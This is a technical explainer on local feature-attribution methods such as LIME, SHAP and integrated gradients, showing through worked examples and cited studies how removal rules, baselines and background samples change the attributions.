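# How Removing Features and Choosing a Baseline Shape Local Explanations of Machine Learning Models

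## Masks, rebuilt inputs and what a local explanation measures

A local explanation of a machine learning model covers a single prediction, such as the diagnosis for one patient or the label on one photograph, while a global explanation describes the model's behaviour across a whole dataset. Most local explanations are feature attributions, which give each feature a number that represents its contribution to the model's output. A feature may be a column in a table, a word in a text or a region of an image. People want these numbers because neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees are too complicated to read directly. Two of the most widely used attribution methods are LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), from 2016, and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), from 2017.

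*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, illustrates local explanation with a medical example. A model predicts from a list of symptoms that a patient has the flu. LIME marks sneezing and headache as contributing to that prediction, and the lack of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can compare this short list with what she knows about flu and decide whether to trust the prediction.

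The scores describe the model, not the illness. Sarpong and Commey (2026) warn in their survey of such methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that attributions support causal claims only under assumptions about how the data arose, and that researchers rarely state those assumptions. Even as a description of the model, the score for headache is ambiguous. It depends on what the output would have been "without the headache", which could mean that the patient has no headache or that the record leaves the question blank. A model trained on complete records can process the record of a patient with no headache, but it usually has no way to process a blank answer.

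### From a mask to a score

LIME and SHAP follow the same steps. The analyst first chooses d simplified features, which need not be the model's own inputs. A text classifier may work on word embeddings (long vectors of numbers that represent words), while the explanation refers only to which words are present. An image classifier takes three colour values per pixel, while the explanation refers to superpixels, which are contiguous patches of similar pixels. This choice limits what the explanation can show. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures as retro. The presence or absence of superpixels cannot explain that prediction, because the tone covers all of them.

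A mask, written z′, is a vector with one entry per simplified feature, where one means keep the feature and zero means remove it. The instance x has its own mask, x′, which is all ones for a complete table row. With d simplified features there are 2^d possible masks, which is 1,024 for ten features and over a billion for thirty, so for most models the software can only sample them. LIME randomly chooses how many features to keep, then which ones.

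The model needs a full input, so the reconstruction function h_x converts the mask into one. In the simplest version, kept features retain their values from x, and removed features take theirs from a fixed reference input called the baseline. LIME's image explanations turn removed superpixels grey, and its text explanations set the count of a removed word to zero. Some versions of h_x return a distribution over inputs instead of a single input. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, which introduced SHAP, point out that h_x(x′) = x even though x′ may hold less information than x. An all-ones mask is the same vector for every patient, so h_x can restore a particular patient's record only because the analyst builds a separate h_x for each instance.

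The software then runs the model f on the rebuilt inputs and records the outputs f(h_x(z′)). What remains is to boil a long list of outputs down to one number per feature, and both methods do so with an additive formula over the mask:

g(z′) = φ₀ + Σᵢ φᵢ z′ᵢ

Here φ₀ is the value of g when the mask removes everything, and φᵢ is the attribution of feature i. Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods, including LIME, produce explanations of this form.

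The formula's inputs are masks, although readers can easily mistake it for a linear model of patients. Changing z′ᵢ from 0 to 1 replaces whatever h_x had put in the headache column with the patient's actual value, rather than changing the patient from having no headache to having one. So φᵢ reflects the difference between an actual value and a substitute, and a different substitute can produce a different φᵢ even if the model is unchanged.

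### The value function and the Shapley value

SHAP takes its way of summarising from cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide the proceeds of a joint effort. The features are the players, and the game is a value function v that assigns to each set S of features the output v(S) from keeping only those features. When h_x returns a single input, v(S) = f(h_x(z′)), where z′ is 1 for features in S and 0 for the rest. When h_x returns a distribution, v(S) is the average output over that distribution. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) call this construction the local explanation game in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*.

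A small game from Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, shows why the division is not obvious. Three players earn 1, 2 and 4 when each works alone. In pairs, players 1 and 2 earn 3, players 1 and 3 earn 5, and players 2 and 3 earn 7. All three together earn 8, and the empty set earns nothing. Scoring each player by the average earnings of the sets that include that player gives 4.25, 5 and 6, which add up to far more than 8. A subtler fault is that player 1 scores 4.25 despite adding exactly 1 to every set. If player 2 added 3 more to every set she joined, player 1's score would rise to 5.75, even though player 1's own contribution had not changed.

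The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, has neither fault. Let the players enter one at a time in a random order, and note how much v rises when player i enters. The average rise over all d! orders is player i's Shapley value. Orders in which the same set S comes before i give the same rise, so one can group them:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. In the game above, player 2 adds 2 to the empty set, 2 to {1}, 3 to {3} and 3 to {1, 3}. The weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so player 2's Shapley value is 2.5. Two cruder summaries are also common. One measures the change when a player is added to the empty set, and the other measures the change when a player is removed from the full set. The same game yields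 four different sets of scores.

| Summary of the same game | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over sets that include the player | 4.25 | 5 | 6 | 15.25 |
| Add the player to the empty set | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Take the player out of the full set | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Shapley value | 1 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 8 |

The Shapley value is the only scoring formula with all four of the following properties. The scores add up to the difference between v for the full set and v for the empty set (efficiency). Two players who make equal contributions to every set get equal scores (symmetry). A player who never changes v scores zero (the null or dummy property). If two games are added together, each player's scores add too (additivity). These properties place no condition on where v comes from, so the uniqueness theorem that Lundberg and Lee prove for SHAP holds only for a given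 h_x.

In an explanation, the empty set rarely has a value of zero, because the model still returns an output, φ₀, when h_x has replaced every feature. The attributions sum to f(x) − φ₀, so a removal rule that changes φ₀ also changes their total.

### Three separate choices

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, examined 26 explanation methods and found that three choices specify each one: how to remove features, which model output to study, and how to summarise the effects. The options for each choice can be combined freely, and the researchers built and compared more than 60 new methods by mixing them.

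The rows of the table above differ only in the summary, and most have well-known counterparts. RISE, a method for images, averages the model's output over masks that keep a given region, much like the top row. Occlusion, an older image method, removes one patch at a time, so it needs only one masked input per patch, but it works poorly when features duplicate each other. Covert and colleagues note that removing one of a group of correlated features may hardly change the output, so every feature in the group can score close to zero even when the group matters a great deal.

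The choice of model output gets less attention. For a classifier, it may be the probability of one class, the log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which stretches out differences near 0 and 1), or the loss, which measures how wrong the prediction is given the true label. Occlusion and a later method called CXPlain both remove features one at a time and replace them with zeros, but occlusion measures the change in the prediction and CXPlain measures the change in the loss. Suppose the flu model is wrong about a patient and headache pushed it towards the mistake. Headache then raises the prediction but also increases the loss, so an analyst who looks only at the sign of the score needs to know which output the method used.

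Other methods differ only in how they remove features. QII (Quantitative Input Influence) and the 2010 version of IME (Interactions-based Method for Explanation) both compute Shapley values for a model's prediction. QII draws each replacement value from that feature's own values in the data, while IME draws it uniformly from the feature's whole range. The two methods can therefore produce different Shapley values for the same prediction without either result being wrong.

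It is hard to tell from existing comparisons how much this matters in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The methods differed in several respects, so the disagreement cannot all be attributed to removal. For attributions based on Shapley values, though, Sarpong and Commey judge that the value function is often the most consequential modelling choice, and the removal rule is a large part of what defines that function.

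### Why "missing" needs a definition

Most models need a complete input. The function f(x₁, x₂) has no output when x₂ is blank. Filling the blank with zero does not remove the feature, because for most features zero is an ordinary value, as when a customer has a bank balance of zero. In some settings zero is not even possible. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), a paper on explaining neural operators (networks that learn to map one physical field to another), recommends a mean instead of zero for quantities such as permeability and density. Models trained with gaps in the data are an exception, because they learn to treat a reserved value as "unknown".

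Covert and colleagues use two definitions to state what a removal rule must do. A subset function F(x, S) takes an input x and a set S of kept features, and its output must not depend on the removed values, so F(x, S) = F(y, S) whenever x and y agree on every feature in S. A subset extension of f is a subset function that equals f when every feature is kept, so F(x, D) = f(x), where D is the full set of features. Gevaert and Saeys build their theory on operators that meet the same two conditions.

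Filling removed features from a fixed baseline passes both tests, but some other rules in use do not. Because the analyst constructs h_x from x, its definition allows the rebuilt input to retain information about the removed values. For example, blurring part of a photograph removes fine detail but leaves a mountain visible as a large dark shape. LIME's rule for tables also retains information, because its replacement values depend on the original ones. Covert and colleagues argue that neither rule fully removes a feature.

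The two conditions are a minimum. Training a separate model for every subset of features can satisfy them, although the outputs for the smaller subsets then come from models other than the one under study. A baseline can also satisfy them whether or not its values are sensible.

SHAP has a confusingly named property called missingness, which states that if x′ᵢ = 0 then φᵢ = 0. Here x′ is the instance's mask, so the property applies to features with a zero in the mask, not to features whose value is zero. The flu patient's record may hold a 0 under fatigue, but the feature is present, so its mask entry is 1 and its attribution can still be negative. For a table with every column filled in, x′ contains no zeros and the property has no effect. It matters for a text explanation whose mask covers a whole vocabulary, where words that do not occur in the document have a mask entry of zero and must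 get an attribution of zero.

If a feature's value is zero and the baseline value for that feature is also zero, keeping the feature and removing it produce the same rebuilt input. Any attribution that summarizes the resulting differences in the model's output will therefore be zero.

### One prediction, two baselines

A small example illustrates the removal rule. It has two binary features, which represent symptoms that usually occur together. Of all patients, 40% have both symptoms, 40% have neither, 10% have only symptom 1 and 10% have only symptom 2. The model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ returns the value of symptom 1 and does not use symptom 2. The patient has both symptoms, so the instance is (1,1) and the output is 1.

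With two features, there are four possible sets S. The table gives the rebuilt input and the value v(S) for each set, first with (0,0) as the baseline and then with (1,1).

| Kept features | Rebuilt from baseline (0,0) | v(S) | Rebuilt from baseline (1,1) | v(S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0,0) | 0 | (1,1) | 1 |
| symptom 1 | (1,0) | 1 | (1,1) | 1 |
| symptom 2 | (0,1) | 0 | (1,1) | 1 |
| both | (1,1) | 1 | (1,1) | 1 |

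There are only two orders in which to add the features, so each gets a weight of one half:

φ₁ = ½ [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({1,2}) − v({2})]

φ₂ = ½ [v({2}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({1,2}) − v({1})]

With the baseline (0,0), φ₁ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 1 and φ₂ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0, so the attributions are (1, 0). With the baseline (1,1), every difference is zero, so the attributions are (0, 0).

Both calculations use the same model and patient, and both are correct. Each baseline gives a valid subset extension of f, and in each case φ₀ and the attributions add up to the model's output of 1. The baseline (0,0) compares the patient with someone who has neither symptom, so φ₀ = 0 and the attributions sum to 1, with symptom 1 accounting for the whole difference in output. The baseline (1,1) compares her with someone who has the same symptoms, so φ₀ = 1 and the attributions sum to 0 because there is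 no difference to explain.

The two answers differ only because of the removal rule, so a different summary would not make them agree. The model is additive, so adding features to the empty set, removing them from the full set, or fitting the additive formula to all four masks without a penalty gives the same attributions as the Shapley value. Fumagalli and colleagues give the general result for a linear model with coefficients βᵢ and a baseline b, where the effect of feature i is βᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ). For this patient, the effect is 1 − b₁ for symptom 1 and zero for symptom 2, whatever the baseline value of symptom 2.

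An analyst who fixes one baseline for a whole dataset will sooner or later meet a patient whose values match it, even if no one would choose that patient's own values as a baseline. Choosing the most typical record doesn't help here, since (0,0) and (1,1) are equally common. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), an audit of how researchers test Shapley explanations, notes that tabular data rarely has a neutral reference point and that moving between zero, the mean and the median can fundamentally change the attributions. *OperatorSHAP* concludes that researchers should report the baseline along with the scores, because each baseline corresponds to a different question.

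Neither calculation used the probabilities 0.4 and 0.1, because scores computed with a fixed baseline don't depend on them. The scores would be the same even if the two symptoms were unrelated. The probabilities matter when the replacement values come from the data, either by averaging over other patients or by inferring the missing symptom from the remaining one.

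## Choosing a baseline or a background sample

The simplest removal rules replace the removed features without considering the kept ones. If a rule removes fatigue from a patient's record, for example, her other symptoms don't affect the replacement value. The software can use one fixed value, or it can try many values and average the model's outputs. Enouen and Liu (2025) note in *INSTASHAP* that these two approaches have been the easiest to use in practice because they run the existing model almost unchanged.

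### What a single baseline can stand for

With a single baseline b, the value function is v(S) = f(x_S, b_rest), where x_S contains the instance's values for the kept features S and b_rest contains the baseline's values for the others. The formula works with any b, so the reasons for choosing a particular baseline must come from outside the formula.

Analysts often choose a baseline to be neutral, meaning that it carries no information, such as an empty string for a text or an all-black image for a photograph. The scores then account for everything the input contributes. Zero is a frequent default, but whether it is neutral depends on how the data was prepared. If each column has had its mean subtracted, zero is the average value. In raw units, zero can be absurd. If a risk model adds 0.1 for each degree Celsius of body temperature, a baseline of zero gives a patient at 39°C an attribution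 of 3.9 for temperature. An equivalent model that uses Fahrenheit gives the same patient, now at 102.2°F, about 5.7, because zero Fahrenheit is much colder than zero Celsius.

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) treats independence from units as an axiom, called affine scale invariance. Shapley values with a fixed baseline satisfy it, but only if the analyst converts the baseline along with the data. A baseline of 37°C, or 98.6°F, gives the feverish patient an attribution of 0.2 in either unit. The baseline must also be converted when the data shift by a constant. If preprocessing adds a constant to every pixel and the network's first layer subtracts it, no prediction changes, but a baseline of zeros now represents a different colour.

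A baseline can also be neutral in the sense that the model is undecided about it. *Best of both worlds* (2021), a paper on explaining image classifiers through human concepts, includes an entropy-maximising baseline among its options. Entropy measures how undecided the classifier is, and the method searches the activations of a hidden layer, not the pixels, for a point near the instance where entropy is highest. For a model with two classes, the most undecided output is 50%, so φ₀ is 0.5 and the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and 0.5, which is easy to interpret. However, the baseline depends on the instance, so scores for two patients are measured against different baselines. Strictly, such a rule also fails the requirement that v(S) must not depend on removed values, since those values helped to choose the baseline.

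Analysts who use the mean or the median as a baseline usually want to know what sets an input apart from a typical one. However, the mean may not resemble any record in the data. In the two-symptom example, the mean record is (0.5, 0.5), a patient with half of each symptom. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) warns that the mean may be a problematic baseline for a model of a physical system if that mean state never occurs, which is common when there are many variables. The median avoids some of this but can lead to quite different scores. In a widely used income dataset, more than 90% of people have no capital gains, so the median is zero and a person without capital gains gets no attribution for them. The mean is above zero, so with the mean as the baseline, the same person can get a negative score for having no capital gains, as most people do.

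The remaining justification for a baseline is that the user cares about one particular comparison. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) gives the example of grading software that awards a student's submission a B+. A sensible reference is a submission that received an A−, the next grade up, rather than the whole pool of submissions. The A− submission is full of information, so it isn't neutral, and it may not be typical of the class, but neither matters here because the student wants to know what separates her work from it.

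### Features that match the baseline

A feature whose value equals its baseline gets an attribution of zero, however much the model relies on it. With a black baseline, every black pixel in a photograph gets zero, including the pixels of a black object that the classifier has recognised.

A black image is a common baseline for models that detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) points out that the lesions are close to black, so their pixels would get very little credit. An explanation could therefore fail to highlight the region a doctor would want to see. Any constant-colour baseline has this problem with regions close to its own colour, so switching to white moves the problem to white regions. *Best of both worlds* reports most of its results with a baseline image of all ones, which has the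 same problem with pixels close to that value.

Sundararajan and Najmi show how the same property can be useful. For example, an applicant whom a model has refused a loan can finish a high school diploma but cannot become younger. If the analyst picks a baseline that matches her on age and everything else she cannot change, those features get zero, and the whole difference in the score is attributed to features she can change. The zero for age then means that the comparison held age constant, and the model may still use age. Sundararajan and Najmi acknowledge the drawback that the user must choose a baseline and keep it in mind when reading the scores.

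### The baseline as the start of a path

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, uses a baseline without switching features fully on or off. It is a standard method for neural networks. The gradient of f with respect to feature i measures how fast the output changes as that feature changes slightly. Taken at the instance alone, it can mislead. A network that is already certain of its answer may hardly react to small changes, so the gradient is close to zero even for features that produced the certainty. Integrated gradients therefore adds up gradients along the straight line from the baseline b to the instance x:

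IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

At α = 0 the input is the baseline, at α = 1 it is the instance, and in between it is a blend of the two. If the instance is a photograph and the baseline is black, the path runs through the same photograph at increasing brightness. Software approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line. The attributions add up to f(x) − f(b), as Shapley values with the same baseline do. The method needs a model with gradients, so it does not work for ensembles of decision trees.

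*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) splits the formula into the difference between input and baseline, xᵢ − bᵢ, and the accumulated gradients it multiplies. The baseline affects both parts, because it also determines the inputs at which the software computes the gradients. A black pixel under a black baseline scores zero here too, since the difference is zero.

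Methods that use the same baseline can still give different attributions, because they can move from the baseline to the instance in different ways. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example f = (x₁ + x₂)³ with the baseline (0, 0) and the instance (5, 1), where the output rises from 0 to 216. Adding x₁ first raises the output by 125, and adding it second raises it by 215. The Shapley value averages the two, so x₁ gets 170 and x₂ gets the remaining 46. Integrated gradients assigns 180 and 36, in the same 5:1 ratio as the feature values. If f is smooth, however, the Shapley calculation converges to integrated gradients when each feature's change is split into smaller and smaller steps and the result is averaged over random orders of all the steps.

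### What experiments on images have found

The original work on integrated gradients suggested a black image or random noise as the baseline, and for some years researchers paid little attention to the effect of this choice. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, examined several baselines and the assumptions implicit in each, using image classification networks as their case study. *FRInGe* (2026) summarises their argument as saying that different baselines encode different notions of what it means for a feature to be missing, which is a reason to use a distribution of baselines instead of one. Expected gradients does this by averaging integrated gradients over baselines drawn from a reference distribution, typically the data.

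*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) measures sensitivity to the choice of baseline. It compares three methods that each follow a different path from a baseline, using 500 ImageNet photographs and one network, ResNet18. The methods are scored with DiffID, on which higher is better.

| Method | Zero image | Mean colour | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.1564 | 0.2720 | 0.3036 |
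| Guided integrated gradients | 0.2540 | 0.3320 | 0.2884 |
| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.3453 | 0.3247 | 0.3138 |

For ordinary integrated gradients, replacing the zero image with a blurred copy of the photograph nearly doubles the score. The paper attributes this to the straight-line path, and presents it as an advantage that its own spectral method's scores vary less across baselines. But each method does best with a different baseline, and the guided method beats the spectral one with the mean-colour image, so the choice of baseline can change which method ranks first. These results come from one network and one score, in a paper that proposes one of the competing methods, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, the differences between baselines are as large as many differences between methods, and anyone comparing attribution methods needs to hold the baseline fixed or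 report several.

### Averaging over background data

When no single reference stands out, the analyst can use many. Marginal removal draws the removed features from the data without regard to the kept ones and averages the outputs:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

In practice, the software takes a background sample of real records. For each record, it builds an input with the instance's values for the features in S and the record's values for the rest, then runs the model. The average of the outputs is v(S). Because the removed features' values all come from the same record, this method preserves correlations among them but loses any correlation between them and the kept features. According to Covert and colleagues, the method is the default in the SHAP software. Many authors call it interventional because, as Sarpong and Commey note, it corresponds to setting the kept features by hand.

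In the running example, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, the patient has both symptoms, and half of all patients have symptom 1. The average output is 0.5 when neither symptom is kept, 1 when only symptom 1 is kept, 0.5 when only symptom 2 is kept, and 1 when both are kept. So φ₁ = ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.5 and φ₂ = 0. These attributions, (0.5, 0), are halfway between those for the baseline (0, 0), which are (1, 0), and those for the baseline (1, 1), which are (0, 0).

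A baseline of (0.5, 0.5) would also have given (0.5, 0), and for a linear model the mean baseline and marginal removal always agree. For other models they can differ. The next example keeps the same data and patient but changes the model to f = x₁x₂, which returns 1 only for patients with both symptoms.

| Kept features | Mean values inserted | Outputs averaged |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.4 |
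| symptom 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| symptom 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| both | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution of each symptom | 0.375 | 0.3 |

The whole difference comes from the first row. The symptoms tend to occur together, so 40% of patients have both, and the average output is 0.4. Multiplying the two means gives 0.25, which would be the average output if the symptoms were unrelated. The mean baseline also depends on the model's output for half a symptom, a value no patient has. A decision tree that agrees with x₁x₂ on every real patient may return 0 or 1 at (0.5, 0.5), depending on its thresholds, and the mean-baseline scores then become 0.5 each or zero each. Marginal removal gives 0.3 each for all of these models because it only inserts values that occur in the column. It can still combine values that never occur together, however.

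QII draws each removed feature separately from its column, which also destroys the correlations among the removed features. The resulting distribution is called a product of marginals. Merrick and Taly call it "joint-marginal", which is confusing because Covert and colleagues use "joint marginal" for the rule that draws the removed features together. The average output of x₁x₂ with both features removed is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 under the product of marginals, and each symptom gets an attribution of 0.375. Sundararajan and Najmi make the same point with two features that always agree, where the average output is 0.5 under the real distribution and 0.25 under the product.

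IME draws values uniformly, without using the data. It also gives 0.375 here, but only because each symptom occurs in exactly half the patients.

Merrick and Taly show how much the frequencies can matter, using a toy model for a moving company that hires every man and no women. In their data, 90% of applicants are men. For a male applicant who is a good lifter, the attribution for being male is only 0.10 under marginal removal or a product of marginals. It rises to 0.50 with uniform draws and to 1 with one woman as the baseline. Being male completely determines the outcome, but the average prediction is already 0.9, so only 0.1 is left to explain relative to the pool of applicants. This is a milder form of the black-pixel problem, since nine in ten references match the applicant on the feature that matters. An auditor looking for sex discrimination who relied on the default would see a small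 attribution and might not investigate further.

Uniform sampling avoids that problem but can produce unrealistic references. Using the income dataset, Merrick and Taly explained an unexpectedly low prediction for a highly educated person with no capital gains. Uniform sampling assigned −0.79 to capital gains and almost nothing to any other feature, whereas marginal removal assigned −0.03 to capital gains. A uniform draw from the full range of capital gains almost never lands on exactly zero, so the method compared this person with an unrealistic population in which nearly everyone had investment profits.

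### What the average hides

Merrick and Taly proved that attributions over a background distribution are the average of the attributions from single references. Each reference r defines a game in which removed features take their values from r, and the game for the whole background is the average of these games. The Shapley value is additive, so the attributions for the averaged game equal the average of the attributions for the single-reference games. The result covers marginal removal, products of marginals and uniform draws, which differ only in how much weight each reference gets.

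The model x₁x₂ makes this concrete. The patient has both symptoms, and there are four possible references.

| Reference patient | Share of patients | φ₁ | φ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither symptom | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| both symptoms | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| symptom 1 only | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| symptom 2 only | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The average of 0.3 correctly summarizes the four comparisons, but no single comparison gives that value. In a comparison against a patient with only symptom 1, symptom 2 accounts for the whole difference in the model's output, and against a patient with both symptoms there is no difference to explain.

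Averaging attributions over a background sample can hide a feature's effect when the attributions differ in sign. Merrick and Taly trained a model to predict hourly bicycle rentals and explained one prediction of 210 rentals. The hour of the day had the largest attribution in absolute size in more than 60% of the comparisons with single background examples, but its average attribution was only 3 rentals, compared with 47 for temperature. The hour pushed the prediction up relative to quiet hours and down relative to busy ones, so its attributions mostly cancelled in the average. Merrick and Taly recommend checking the spread of the single-reference attributions before relying on their mean.

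They also grouped the references by the attributions they produce, using k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. For the low income prediction, 55.3% of the references fell into a cluster where every attribution was close to zero. The model scored these people much like the person in question, so comparing against them explained little. Another cluster held just 4.4% of the references. Its members had an average prediction of 0.99, and relative to them capital gains had an attribution of −0.70. Multiplying −0.70 by 4.4% gives about −0.03, which is nearly all of the average attribution for capital gains. Averaging over all the references had made a very strong pattern in this small group look negligible.

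### All applicants or approved applicants

Because the average depends on who is in the background, the analyst can choose the background to fit the question. For example, an invented lender's model computes a risk score of 0.9 − 0.001 × credit score + 0.02 × recently opened accounts. An applicant with a credit score of 700 and 6 recent accounts gets a risk score of 0.32, and the lender refuses her. Applicants as a whole average a credit score of 700 and 3 recent accounts, while approved applicants average 760 and 2. The model is linear, so each feature's attribution is its coefficient times the applicant's value minus the background average, with the subtraction done first.

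Compared with all applicants, her credit score contributes 0 and her accounts contribute 0.02 × 3 = 0.06. Compared with approved applicants, her credit score contributes 0.001 × 60 = 0.06 and her accounts contribute 0.02 × 4 = 0.08. An explanation based on the first comparison would show her credit score as playing no part because the score is ordinary among all applicants, even though it is low among approved applicants.

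Merrick and Taly found this pattern in real data from Lending Club, an American loan company. Their model predicts whether a borrower will default, and they set a threshold that accepts 15% of applications. They explained why the model rejected a high-income borrower whose predicted risk of default was 0.28.

| Feature | Compared with all applicants | Compared with accepted applicants |
|---|---|---|
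| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Address | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Average prediction, φ₀ | 0.14 | 0.05 |

Changing the background lowers φ₀ by 0.09, so the attributions sum to 0.09 more. Of this increase, 0.07 goes to the three features that previously had attributions of zero. The changes are far larger than the sampling error, which was below 0.001 throughout. Merrick and Taly consider the comparison with accepted applicants more apt for a rejected borrower because it leaves out irrelevant comparisons with other rejected people. A bank's risk officer might reasonably prefer the full pool if she wants to know why this application scored twice the average.

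### How many references are enough

A background sample adds sampling noise, which a single baseline doesn't have. The attribution is an average over references, so the usual formula for the error of a mean applies. With N randomly drawn references, the 95% confidence interval for a feature is its average attribution plus or minus 1.96 × s/√N, where s is the standard deviation of the single-reference attributions. Computing it takes no extra model runs if the software keeps the individual results. The formula also works when the software samples the order in which features are added, as long as it draws those orders independently of the references.

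The noise from sampling references can be large. With 100 randomly chosen references, the bicycle model's hour of the day received an attribution of −10 (interval −36 to 15) and the working-day indicator received 8 (interval −1 to 12), so the sign of each was uncertain. With the full test set, the intervals narrowed to 0.0 to 5.1 for the hour and 0.6 to 2.0 for the working day. An analyst with the small sample would have reported that the hour reduced the prediction, when its average effect was slightly positive.

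The width of the first interval implies a standard deviation of about 130 rentals, for a prediction of 210. Since the error falls with the square root of N, making the interval ten times narrower takes a hundred times as many references. Each extra reference requires another model run for every mask. Covering every mask of ten features takes about 100,000 runs with 100 references and over ten million with 10,000. A hundred references was perhaps too few for the bicycle model, but Merrick and Taly observed that the official KernelSHAP software raised a warning when a user supplied more than that.

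No single sample size suits every case, because s depends on the model, the feature and the instance. A narrower background often reduces s, since its members resemble one another, but it also leaves fewer records to draw from. In the income example, the interval was up to ±0.0115 for the cluster with 2.1% of the references, compared with ±0.0004 for the best-estimated feature in the largest cluster. Reusing one fixed sample for every prediction makes the scores reproducible but not more accurate, because any bias in the sample affects every explanation. A tight interval means only that the average over this background is precise, even if the background is the wrong one.

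### Is dependence on the baseline a defect?

Sundararajan and Najmi found that different ways of applying the Shapley value to a model give such different results that the uniqueness theorem becomes meaningless. A company that wants to play down a feature can pick a background sample in which the feature's value is common, as in the hiring example, and report a small score that is mathematically correct.

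Merrick and Taly reply, much as *OperatorSHAP* does, that different baselines correspond to different questions. They draw on research in cognitive psychology, which finds that people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with a normal one. The question "Why did this application score 0.28?" is incomplete until someone specifies what to compare the score with. On this view, the baseline is part of the question, and the user should choose it deliberately instead of accepting the software's default. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* likewise counts an explicit baseline as a possible advantage, because it makes the question explicit.

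The reply seems right for the loan example. Both columns of the Lending Club table are correct, but they reflect different comparisons, and a reader who knows which comparison each column reflects learns more from both than from either alone. A method that returned the same scores for both comparisons would obscure a real difference.

The argument that a different baseline simply answers a different question works less well for defaults that nobody chose. No one wants to know how a patient at 39°C compares with a patient at zero degrees, and it is an error for the answer to change between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Images are harder to judge. A black baseline compares the photograph with darkness, but a person asking why a classifier labelled it a dog rarely has that alternative in mind. Sundararajan and Najmi accept that sometimes no baseline is compelling, and suggest averaging over random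 baselines in those cases. The explanation then depends on a distribution instead of one arbitrary reference, and the average can hide positive and negative attributions that cancel out.

Even a well-chosen question does not fully determine the scores. In the (x₁ + x₂)³ example, both methods compared the same instance with the same baseline but split the total differently. The question "Why 216 and not 0?" fixes the total, but several ways of dividing it are defensible because it does not specify which intermediate inputs to use between the baseline and the instance.

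*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* compared eight removal rules in a study with 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, and 3,735 case reviews. One rule produced contrastive scores by drawing its background only from records with particular model outputs, much as Merrick and Taly did with accepted applicants. Explanations using this rule had 0.68 times the average odds of being rated "clear". The figure was 0.57 for a zero baseline and 1.52, the highest, for drawing each feature separately from its own column. No rule reliably improved the accuracy of the analysts' decisions, but several, including the mean baseline, made the analysts more confident. The clarity ratings suggest that a more specific comparison is not necessarily easier to understand. They are weaker evidence against the contrastive view, because it requires the user to choose the comparison. In this study, the experimenters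 assigned the rule at random and kept the interface the same, so the analysts probably did not read the scores as answers to a question they had asked.

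## Filling in removed features from those that remain

Marginal removal ignores the rest of a patient's record when it fills a gap. Conditional removal draws the removed features from their distribution among patients who share the kept values, then averages the model's output over those draws:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

In the running example, the model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ and the patient has both symptoms. The output is 0.5 with nothing kept and 1 with symptom 1 or both symptoms kept, as under marginal removal. The two rules differ when only symptom 2 is kept. Half of all patients have symptom 2, and four in five of those also have symptom 1, so v({2}) = 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 instead of 0.5. The attributions become:

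φ₁ = ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.8) = 0.35

φ₂ = ½(0.8 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.15

Marginal removal gave 0.5 to symptom 1 and 0 to symptom 2. When all features are removed, both rules average the output over the whole dataset, so they always agree on φ₀ and on the total, and can differ only in how they divide that total. Here conditional removal moves 0.15 from symptom 1 to symptom 2, even though the model never uses symptom 2. Covert and colleagues call this property potentially undesirable.

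### The argument from probability theory

A classifier normally learns to estimate the probability of a label given the full input. To defend conditional removal, Covert and colleagues interpret the output for an incomplete input in the same way, so that v(S) is the model's probability of the label given only the kept features. They also require the outputs for all subsets of features to be consistent with one another under the laws of probability, for some distribution q over inputs.

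The result follows in one line:

q(y | x_S) = Σ q(y, x_rest | x_S) = Σ q(y | x_S, x_rest) × q(x_rest | x_S)

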